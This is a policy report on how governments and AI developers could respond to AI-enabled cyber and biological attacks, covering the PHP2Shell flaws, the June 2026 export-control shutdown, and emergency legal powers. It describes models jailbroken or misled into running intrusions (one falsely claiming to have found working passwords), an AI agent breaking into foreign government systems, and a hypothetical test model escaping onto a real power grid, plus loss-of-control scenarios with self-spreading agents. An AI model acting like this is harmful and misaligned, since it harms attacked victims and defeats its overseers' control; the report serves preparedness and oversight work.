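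The sceptics are probably right that, for the next incident, separating developers' tests from the internet and checking who cloud companies' customers are would prevent more trouble than any plan for shutting down a power grid. But security practice is designed to keep out intruders, so it may not stop authorised agents from causing harm. If thousands of them began to drain a banking system's cash by reacting to one another, a security team might find that each had a valid password and was doing what its owner had asked.

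## What changes when AI is used in a cyber or biological attack?

Whether or not the attacker used AI, engineers have to restore power after a cyberattack blacks out a city, and doctors have to treat patients in an outbreak. Existing disaster and public health plans cover most of this work, and it shouldn't wait for proof that AI was involved. The attacker's use of AI matters more when responders try to find the source of the attack and prevent the next one. AI can also increase the number of attacks they face at once.

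### Looking for the model behind an attack

A victim's computers rarely show which AI model an attacker used, if any. Investigators are more likely to find out from the attacker's own equipment or the developer's records. If criminals broke into a hospital, for example, the FBI could give several AI developers the hospital's network addresses and the names of the attackers' files, and ask them to search recent conversations. A match might identify the attackers' account. The rest of that account's history could be even more useful, because it may include the names of other hospitals that haven't noticed a break-in yet.

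Developers delete many conversations after a set period, and some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep none of theirs. So officials should ask developers to preserve records on the first day, even if they only suspect that AI was involved. The request takes little effort and can be made without alerting the attacker.

Closing the attacker's account is a harder decision because it reveals that someone is watching. The attacker may also open another account or switch to a competitor's model, so developers would need to warn one another. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer has no account to close.

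Responders should also expect imitators, because a jailbreak can be shared in a single message, while hacking skills take years to learn. Anyone who receives the jailbreak can get similar help from the model until the developer blocks it.

### Faster attacks, and more of them

When someone discovers a software flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, called a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Attackers meanwhile try to work out how to exploit the flaw, and a published patch helps them because they can compare the old code with the new. AI can speed up both writing the patch and developing the attack, but it does less to speed up installation at a hospital that has lost track of its old servers or can't restart them during surgery.

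According to Ryan A.'s *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (2026), the security firm Calif used OpenAI's Codex and took less than an hour to work out the later steps of a website break-in, which would usually take a skilled person a few weeks. After another firm disclosed a flaw in the website software WordPress on 17 July 2026, people published demonstration attack tools within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*.

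AI also lets a small group attack many targets at once. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

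Amazon reported a cruder campaign in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when a target was well protected. The security firm Gambit reported a third case that month, in which someone used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies and turned to ChatGPT for further help. OpenAI said its models had refused. An attacker already using two companies' models won't lose much time when one company closes an account.

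A large number of simultaneous attacks can overwhelm responders even if each attack is ordinary. If a national agency has five response teams and each spends a week with a victim, 30 simultaneous victims would keep them busy for six weeks. Officials using the American cyber plan's severity scale rate incidents by their expected harm, so they could rate each of the 30 as minor and miss that together they were overwhelming the response teams. Somebody has to count the attacks as one incident, and an AI developer may be the first to notice the connection if it can see them all in one user's account.

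### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server without logging in. AI was involved in the discovery of the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, and in the attempts to exploit them, though this was not an AI-run attack, since researchers found the flaws and reported them. Governments had to respond within hours.

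A developer had seen signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. Nobody could show how to attack it, and each possible repair risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers, called the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

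Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme for securing widely used software. Twelve days later, on 11 August, it reported a working attack based on the problem from 2024. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the discovery to Calif's use of the GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on 24 August. Three teams had reported it within two weeks, so the maintainers could hardly assume that attackers would not find it too.

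The maintainers spent two months preparing patches in secret with the researchers and some large internet companies. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group also brought in the Super Intelligence Force, the National Cyber Director's office, CISA and foreign partners. The maintainers planned to publish the patches on Thursday, 22 October.

On Tuesday afternoon, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, and people immediately started looking for the flaws. The maintainers brought the patch's release forward to Wednesday. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack. Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, gave it to its users more than six hours before the official release. This let attackers study the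 fix while most website owners were still waiting for it.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak.

For most of a day, website owners knew about a critical flaw and could not fix it. EU cybersecurity officials advised anyone unable to apply the patches to take their sites offline (KSL, *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*). Britain took down more than 30 government services, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French authorities also closed sites. Nintendo was among the companies that suspended services (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). Cloudflare, whose network screens traffic for many websites, began blocking suspected attacks at 3:02 a.m. UTC on Wednesday (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP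 Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*).

On 26 October, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to install the patches within three days. By then, website operators had patched more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services visible on the internet, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). About half of PHP websites run versions too old to receive a patch, and many probably have no one maintaining them.

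OpenAI has since asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to get back into systems they own or are authorised to manage and repair them. This might be the only practical way to fix some forgotten government servers. But it would mean changing software on machines that nobody has checked for years, so a faulty repair could cause the outage it was supposed to prevent.

### Emergency or overreaction?

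The expected wave of break-ins did not come in October. Security companies saw thousands of failed attempts, and two companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks but later withdrew the claims. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the first confirmed success was against a decoy server set up by researchers at Perplexity. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

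The response looks reasonable given what officials knew on the Tuesday night. If they had left the sites running and the attacks had worked, intruders could have taken data or hidden in the servers for later. Taking a website down for a day is much easier to reverse than either. Closing sites would have been harder to justify for services that people urgently needed, such as a hospital's emergency systems.

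Predictions about AI were also too pessimistic in this case. On 21 October, Greig's report warned that most attackers could use AI to build a working attack in under an hour. Experts did not publicly work out how to exploit the flaws until the following Sunday, five days after the leak. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the difficulty of the flaws helped, as did the weeks that large hosting companies had for preparation. Whittaker also says the secrecy largely held, while TechTarget describes the disclosure as unravelling. Both descriptions are partly right, because news of the flaws got out early but most attackers still had to find the method themselves.

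No one can tell how much harm the shutdowns prevented and how much would never have happened anyway. Some attackers may also have got in unnoticed. Amazon reported some exploitation before the patches came out, which Whittaker takes as a sign that skilled attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

Public attention moved on before the repairs were finished. On 19 November, PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). News of another flaw that reopened the same route of attack followed four days later (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). An official who had closed the incident in early November would have had to reopen it.

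The reviews' most useful finding for governments is probably that the bug was already known in 2024. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) emphasises that only a small team of maintainers knew about it. They lacked both the people and a good way to choose between imperfect repairs. AI has since added to their work. Between July and mid-October 2026, they published 15 flaws and went through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A German government agency had paid for the audit that led to the first signs of trouble. Paying for the repairs as well would have cost very little compared with closing government websites in several countries.

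### When there is no quick patch

The cryptography discoveries of late 2026 are harder to deal with than the PHP flaws because encryption is built into payment systems, phones, government networks and much old equipment. Replacing it can take years and doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied and is waiting to decrypt.

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found. In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request went beyond the NSA's public warning of 2 December.

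The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December and did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

A pause would make sense if the two companies were the only ones who could make such discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume this, and favoured careful disclosure over slower research. The PHP case supports her, since three teams found the same problem within two weeks. Still, a short pause might give defenders time to replace the most exposed systems before the next discovery. It would help only if they used the time and knew enough about the weaknesses to choose what to replace first.

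The NSA also has two jobs that can conflict, protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones. Its spies may want to exploit a weakness that worries its defenders. That is a good reason to have someone outside the agency help decide how long the findings stay secret.

### Recognising a biological attack

The first patients in a biological attack might not look unusual, because many dangerous infections begin with a fever and a cough. The people exposed may also go home to several cities before they feel ill, so each hospital sees only one or two cases.

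Health agencies can notice an unusual pattern of illness in a few ways. Many emergency departments send them daily counts of patients' symptoms, which can reveal a sudden rise before doctors have a diagnosis. Laboratories can test a sample for known pathogens, or read its genetic sequence if those tests find nothing. Wastewater testing can detect infections among people who have not seen a doctor. It can show which area has an infection but not who has it, and routine tests only check for a list of known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen, but it costs more and produces many results that someone has to interpret.

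Detecting a biological attack can depend heavily on an alert doctor, as it did with the anthrax letters of 2001. The first known letters were postmarked 18 September, and a Florida laboratory confirmed the first case on 4 October, after a specialist noticed something odd in a patient's sample. By then, several people in New York and New Jersey had skin infections that their doctors had not identified as anthrax.

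Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. With a contagious disease, the same delay would do much more harm. If cases double every three days, there are about 25 times as many after two weeks.

Officials may recognise an outbreak long before they realise it was an attack. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health investigators detected the outbreak quickly but did not establish that it was deliberate until about a year later, after the group's leader had accused some of its members. During such a delay, nobody would have a reason to ask an AI company for its records, and the company might delete them before anyone asked.

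A developer's own monitoring could shorten this delay. If a company has flagged a user for asking about a rare pathogen, and hospitals in the same region then report an unusual illness, health officials need to see both together. Neither would be conclusive alone, but together they would be enough for a laboratory to run a test it might otherwise have skipped.

### Treatment and blame

After the anthrax letters of 2001, American health officials offered preventive antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed. They could do this quickly because the drugs already existed and the government had a stockpile.

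A new or altered virus would be harder to treat, so hospitals would at first have to rely on isolation, protective equipment and general care. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast by earlier standards. Health organisations now aim for 100 days. AI may help researchers design a vaccine sooner, but they would still need to test it on people and manufacture it.

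The attacker's conversations with an AI model could help doctors treat victims, since they might show which organism the attacker worked on or whether the attacker tried to make it resist a particular drug. Doctors would want that information immediately, while prosecutors might prefer to keep it confidential. The health department should get the medically relevant parts first, through someone who can remove anything that would help another attacker.

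Identifying the attacker can take far longer than treating the patients. The FBI closed its investigation of the anthrax letters in 2010, more than eight years after they were mailed. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had died in 2008, was responsible, but a scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. A pathogen's genes may contain signs of deliberate alteration, but investigators can't tell from them whether the person who altered it had help from a chatbot. Records of orders for equipment and genetic material, together with model logs, may be better evidence.

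### How much does AI help a biological attacker?

Tests of knowledge and tests of practical ability produce different results. The 2025 *Virology Capabilities Test* consists of difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Such a model could clearly help someone already working in a laboratory who gets stuck.

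In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. For eight weeks they practised harmless tasks in a laboratory that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

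That trial is the best evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quickly turn a beginner into a bioweapon maker. But it tested models from mid-2025, which are now badly out of date, and gave participants only eight weeks. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help with basic technique and may benefit more from advice on a difficult problem. A government shouldn't conclude from it that today's models would give an attacker little help.

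Once responders have evidence that a particular attacker used a model, they need to know what the model contributed and whether anyone else has had the same help from it. They can't learn either of these things from the average effect on beginners, so they can leave that part of the argument to researchers.

### Is it worth restricting the model?

| | AI-enabled cyberattack | AI-enabled biological attack |
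|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can reach many victims within minutes or hours | Illness usually takes days to appear, and an outbreak can last for months |
| Visibility | Obvious if services fail; spying can stay hidden for months | Patients are visible, but the attack may look like a natural outbreak |
| Reversibility | Staff can usually restore systems, but cannot recall copied data | Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen or reverse a death |
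| Value of restricting the model after the attack begins | High if the AI is still doing the work on a developer's servers; low if the attacker has a private copy | Little effect on the current outbreak; may prevent another attack |

In the spying campaign that Anthropic described, Claude carried out most of the operation, so closing an account could interrupt an intrusion in progress. Closing the account would be less effective once the attackers had stolen passwords or installed software that could run without the model. The first few hours therefore matter, and a developer with good evidence should usually close the account without waiting for officials to agree on who was responsible. The exception is when investigators are watching the account to find other victims, and even then somebody should set a time limit.

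A biological attacker may have received the model's last advice months before anyone fell ill, so suspending the account on the day of the first diagnosis won't help that patient. Preserving the logs is more urgent, and the developer should then search for other people who asked for the same kind of help. If it finds someone still preparing an attack, the police might be able to stop them.

Withdrawing a whole model would be much harder to justify in either case. In a cyberattack, defenders may need it as much as the attackers do. OpenAI's plan for dealing with serious flaws includes using frontier models to look for ways around a new patch, which might catch an incomplete repair like the one PHP had to fix in November. Withdrawing the model from everyone could slow the repairs while an attacker moved to a different one. In an outbreak, hospitals and vaccine researchers may be using the same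 model. Blocking a narrow set of dangerous biological requests would disrupt their work less, provided approved laboratories could still get access.

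## What can a government order AI companies to do in an emergency?

A developer can quickly close an account or take a model off its own servers, and in an emergency it would probably do so if officials asked. A government needs legal powers for cases where a company disputes the evidence, refuses, or wants an official order to show its customers. The United States has no law written for this purpose. In June 2026 it used export controls instead, and two of the world's most capable models went offline everywhere for 18 days.

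### What companies can do at once

Tech Policy Press (2024) lists ways a developer can restrict a model it has already released, though almost none of them work on an open-weight model. The developer can block particular users or admit only people it has vetted. It can limit how often people use the model, which would slow a mass phishing campaign. It can also switch off a capability, such as acting without human approval, or forbid certain uses, such as work on critical infrastructure. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

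Withdrawing a model is quick, but a narrower restriction may need new engineering. To block one technique for bypassing the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. In an emergency, a developer could withdraw a model first and restore it once a narrower restriction was ready.

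Developers can pause a training run with little loss, because engineers routinely save copies of the unfinished model. A cloud company can suspend a customer who breaks its terms of service. Either can immediately stop deleting records, but federal law generally bars communications providers from disclosing customers' conversations, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Engineers can join a call with the FBI the same evening.

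A developer that has prepared for it can also keep a model running for defenders while withdrawing it from everyone else. Anthropic already offered the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders as Mythos 5.

### Export controls and the June shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about this. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the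 United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department had used private letters like this fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. But the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department cited two powers in the letter, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

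Both are doubtful here, for reasons given in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if existing controls already covered it.

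The evidence behind the order also looks weak. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though it says the government's testers at CAISI agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

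Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the Super Intelligence Force, gave a different account in October. He said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model the government knew to be jailbroken, and that export controls followed within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Both accounts may be right, because a company that thought the jailbreak was trivial might well have declined to withdraw the model. Michael also said that export controls were an appropriate way to deal with uncooperative AI companies, so developers should probably expect another such order in the next serious dispute.

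As a crisis tool, the order was fast but badly targeted. It did not legally restrict American users, so an American attacker would have lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. It also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models, although some of them might be the people best able to fix the problem in a real emergency. Commerce did not exempt those employees and some trusted partners until 26 June, and then only for Mythos 5. If attackers had been using another model that month, American defenders would have spent two weeks without one of their best tools.

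No court ruled on any of this, so nobody knows whether it is lawful, and the government can try the same thing again. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### The Defense Production Act

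Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines what the act would allow.

The act's best-established power is the priority order, which requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. This could help an agency that needed a frontier model during an attack, when other customers wanted it too. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so the power could help defenders of the electricity grid as well as the armed forces. In an emergency, the rules allow the government to require a company to respond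 to an order in as little as six hours.

The president can also compel companies to accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he or she considers necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. An official might try to stop a training run by allocating the data centre's computing power to something else. That would be a new use of the power, and a judge might object that Congress meant it to make companies supply things, not stop work.

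Rozenshtein distinguishes between demanding an existing product and demanding a new one. The government has a reasonable argument for getting a model on different contractual terms, but a weaker one for making a developer retrain the model, because companies can normally reject orders for things they don't supply. This could matter if defenders wanted a version without safeguards and the developer had never offered one. Priority orders also don't apply to employment contracts, so the government could not use them to draft a developer's engineers.

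The Defense Production Act's information-gathering power may be more useful for obtaining logs. President Biden used it to make developers report on training and safety tests, under an order that the Trump administration later rescinded.

A company might prefer an order under the Defense Production Act to a voluntary request, because the act protects companies from liability for complying. That protection is permanent, but most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On 8 October, the government announced up to $150 million of refinery funding under the act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). This suggests the act was still in use, though funding is separate from the power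 to give orders. During a lapse, agencies can't place new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the act for five years, which would make it safer to include in a response plan.

### Sanctions, telecoms and disaster law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. If a foreign group stole a model's weights, the Treasury could freeze the group's money and forbid American cloud companies to serve it. But the act exempts "informational materials", and the operator of a website hosting published weights might claim that exemption. Courts may also read the act narrowly, since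 the Supreme Court has struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on it. The act would be hard to apply to an American model that has copied itself onto American servers with no foreigner involved.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government close or take over radio stations after the president proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. It can do the same to wire communications, which might include parts of the internet, only after the president proclaims a war or a threat of war. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a data centre counts as a communications facility. Even if it does, the section is better suited to cutting a network link than to withdrawing one model.

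The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lets FEMA assign work to other agencies but gives the president no general power over AI companies.

CISA's emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies. CISA could order all of them to disconnect a dangerous model, as it ordered them to install the PHP patches in October, but a bank or a hospital could ignore the directive. CISA can also subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of certain vulnerable systems so it can warn them.

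### Warrants and court orders

Courts are most useful for getting evidence. Investigators can require a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days, and then another 90, without a judge's approval. This requirement probably covers AI developers that store customers' conversations. A judge can approve a search warrant within hours, but investigators need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. Probable cause may be difficult to show if AI agents have rented and paid for servers.

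In 2021, the FBI got a warrant to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States without first asking the owners. The FBI might use a similar warrant to remove copies of a model from hijacked machines.

Ordering a company to build something new is harder. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, in some cases by writing custom software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Rozenshtein recalls that one magistrate judge refused, saying the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". A developer might raise the same objection if ordered to write a program to search for its escaped model.

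The table matches these powers to the actions that responders might need.

| Action | Best existing US power | Main doubt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Export controls | May not cover remote use; aimed only at foreigners | Large |
| Stop a training run | Perhaps the Defense Production Act's allocation power | Would be a novel use | Large |
| Suspend a customer's computing | Sanctions on foreign customers; court orders in criminal cases | AI agents may have no known owner | Large in a loss of control, smaller for an ordinary attacker |
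| Hand over logs | Warrants, subpoenas and the Defense Production Act | The company may already have deleted them | Small |
| Lend staff | None that clearly applies | Engineers can refuse or resign | Moderate, since most companies would want to help |
| Keep a model running for defenders | Defense Production Act priority orders | The power may have lapsed | Small |

The gaps in the government's powers are largest where it wants a company to stop doing something. Officials could obtain a developer's logs fairly easily, but might have no clear power to act on what they found.

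### Britain and the European Union

British ministers have a much broader power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations with almost the same force as an act of Parliament. They can do so only if the emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the need to act is urgent, and existing law is inadequate or too slow. Ministers could use the regulations to order a data centre in Britain to shut down or to require internet companies to block a service.

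Strong safeguards limit the regulations. They must be proportionate, courts can review them, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Even with approval they last no more than 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use the act even for COVID-19, so an AI emergency could be the first time they use it. They would have little power over an American developer whose staff and servers were all in the United States.

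Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

This power is clearer than anything in American law, but it is designed for regulation rather than emergencies. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can skip this step if the matter is urgent. The power covers a model's availability on the European market, so it would not stop a training run in Texas or a developer's internal use of an unreleased model.

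### What American companies have promised

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Trump administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

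The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

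These measures might prevent an incident or reveal one sooner, but they don't commit the companies to any particular conduct during one. Under the accord, the companies have not agreed to answer an official's call within an hour, preserve logs on request or keep a model running for hospitals. Anthropic made some similar commitments on its own after the June shutdown, including telling the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. Adding them to the accord would burden the other companies very little.

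The incident-readiness practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are also voluntary. Their definitions of control incidents and near misses could help developers and officials understand each other in an emergency, but the practices don't give officials any power to order a shutdown.

Even voluntary help depends partly on law. A federal law on cyber threat information legally protects companies that share technical details of an attack, but Congress had extended it only until 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the law lapsed, a developer's lawyers might reasonably want more time before letting engineers send anything to CISA.

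### Who should have to be convinced?

Congress could create a power designed for AI emergencies. The main proposals differ on who would have to be convinced before a model goes offline.

A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would require the government to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control very broadly and would let Homeland Security decide. Rasser proposes a permanent review agency with emergency powers, graduated remedies and protections against political or industry control.

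OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the tests ran late. The tests would give responders better information about a model but would not help them stop it.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists, who rated government-imposed restrictions among the least promising ways to reduce catastrophic risk. But the survey took place in early 2025 and asked about incentives for developers. Restrictions could still be necessary for a few days in a crisis, even if they are a poor way to improve a company's everyday behaviour.

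Anthropic's court test would probably have prevented the June shutdown, because Commerce would have struggled to show that a technique threatened imminent catastrophe when weaker models could reproduce its results. The same test could fail badly in a real loss of control. If AI agents started on 300 servers and the number of servers they used doubled every 12 hours, they would be on 19,200 by the end of a three-day hearing. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster, sometimes without hearing the other side, so delay is a less serious problem than having to prove so early that a catastrophe is imminent.

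A better rule would let a named official order an immediate shutdown of no more than 72 hours and require a judge's approval to extend it. The judge would need to see classified evidence and hear from the developer. In June, both models would have been back by Monday evening unless Commerce had convinced a judge to extend the shutdown. The official should not be able to order another 72 hours on the same evidence, since repeated orders could prolong a shutdown without a judge's approval. Orders to preserve logs or suspend a few suspicious accounts could have a lower standard of proof, since mistaken orders of this kind do much less damage.

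Time limits and judges offer less protection against threats. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The Pentagon later dropped that threat and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a step that Lawfare argued went beyond what the law allowed. Rasser notes that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, because Michael had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar".

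Threats could also discourage reporting, because Michael is building the reporting channel and a developer may fear that a candid report will lead to export controls. The official who receives reports should therefore not decide penalties, and every shutdown order should go to an inspector general or a congressional committee within a day.

Customers need protection even when an order is justified. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases can't replace it at short notice. Where it is safe, the order should let the developer move customers to an older model, as Anthropic now does with blocked requests, and should give essential services time to switch. Congress could also compensate businesses for losses from a shutdown that a court later finds unjustified. That would help companies like Legion and give officials a reason to check the evidence before ordering a shutdown.

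## How would governments deal with each other and with the public?

An AI incident may extend beyond a government's borders, where most of its legal powers don't apply. The servers running a stolen or escaped model may be in one country, the suspects in another and the victims in a dozen more. In June 2026, an American company's AI agent broke into Australian government systems. As far as public accounts show, Australia learned of it from the company rather than the US government.

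Police already have one fast way to get help abroad. More than 70 countries, but not China or Russia, have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to staff a contact point around the clock. Through these contact points, the FBI can ask a foreign police force to have computer records preserved before a company deletes them, although getting the records often takes months.

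### Mistaking an accident for an attack

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, two teenagers in California, coached by a young Israeli, broke into American military computers. Officials at first suspected Iraq.

An AI agent could cause the same mistake and leave governments less time to correct it. Xiao (2026) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government could easily read an AI system's unintended cyber action as deliberate hostility and retaliate before it had the information to know better. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the danger only in general terms, so a specific example is useful.

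Suppose an American developer is testing how well an unreleased model finds flaws in power-grid software. The model is supposed to attack a practice copy, but someone has left the test connected to the internet, and the model finds the real software at a grid operator in southern China. This happens during a week of Chinese naval exercises around Taiwan.

On Monday night, Chinese engineers discover an intruder in the computers that control their substations. It is working from American servers and using previously unknown flaws, and it has taken nothing that a criminal could sell. To the engineers, this looks like preparation for war, which is how American agencies have described Chinese break-ins at US power and water companies. On Tuesday, Beijing demands an explanation. The Pentagon and the NSA check their own operations and find nothing, so the State Department denies any American involvement.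 The developer has the transcripts, but nobody there has read them.

On Wednesday, Chinese investigators trace the servers to the developer, which also has Pentagon contracts, and the denial now looks like a lie. China's military hackers break into an American grid operator, perhaps only to gain leverage. Officials in Washington still don't know about the test, so they see an unprovoked intrusion during a Taiwan crisis. Some of them want to retaliate before China can cut the power.

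The government's honest but mistaken denial causes most of the harm in this scenario. On Tuesday, it would have done better to say that it knew of no such operation, was asking its AI developers, and would call back that evening. If China had also sent the servers' addresses, the developer could have recognised them and stopped its agent within the hour.

China might not believe the explanation, since any government caught attacking a power grid would want to blame a runaway AI. The developer could hand over the relevant part of its logs, but logs can be forged. Stopping the agent at a time announced in advance, while the Chinese engineers watched, would probably be more persuasive. A deliberate attacker could stage that too, but it would at least end the intrusion.

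A warning also has to reach the people who will see the alarming signal. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had given notice of the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed it on to the radar crews.

### Three crises and an argument about cooperation

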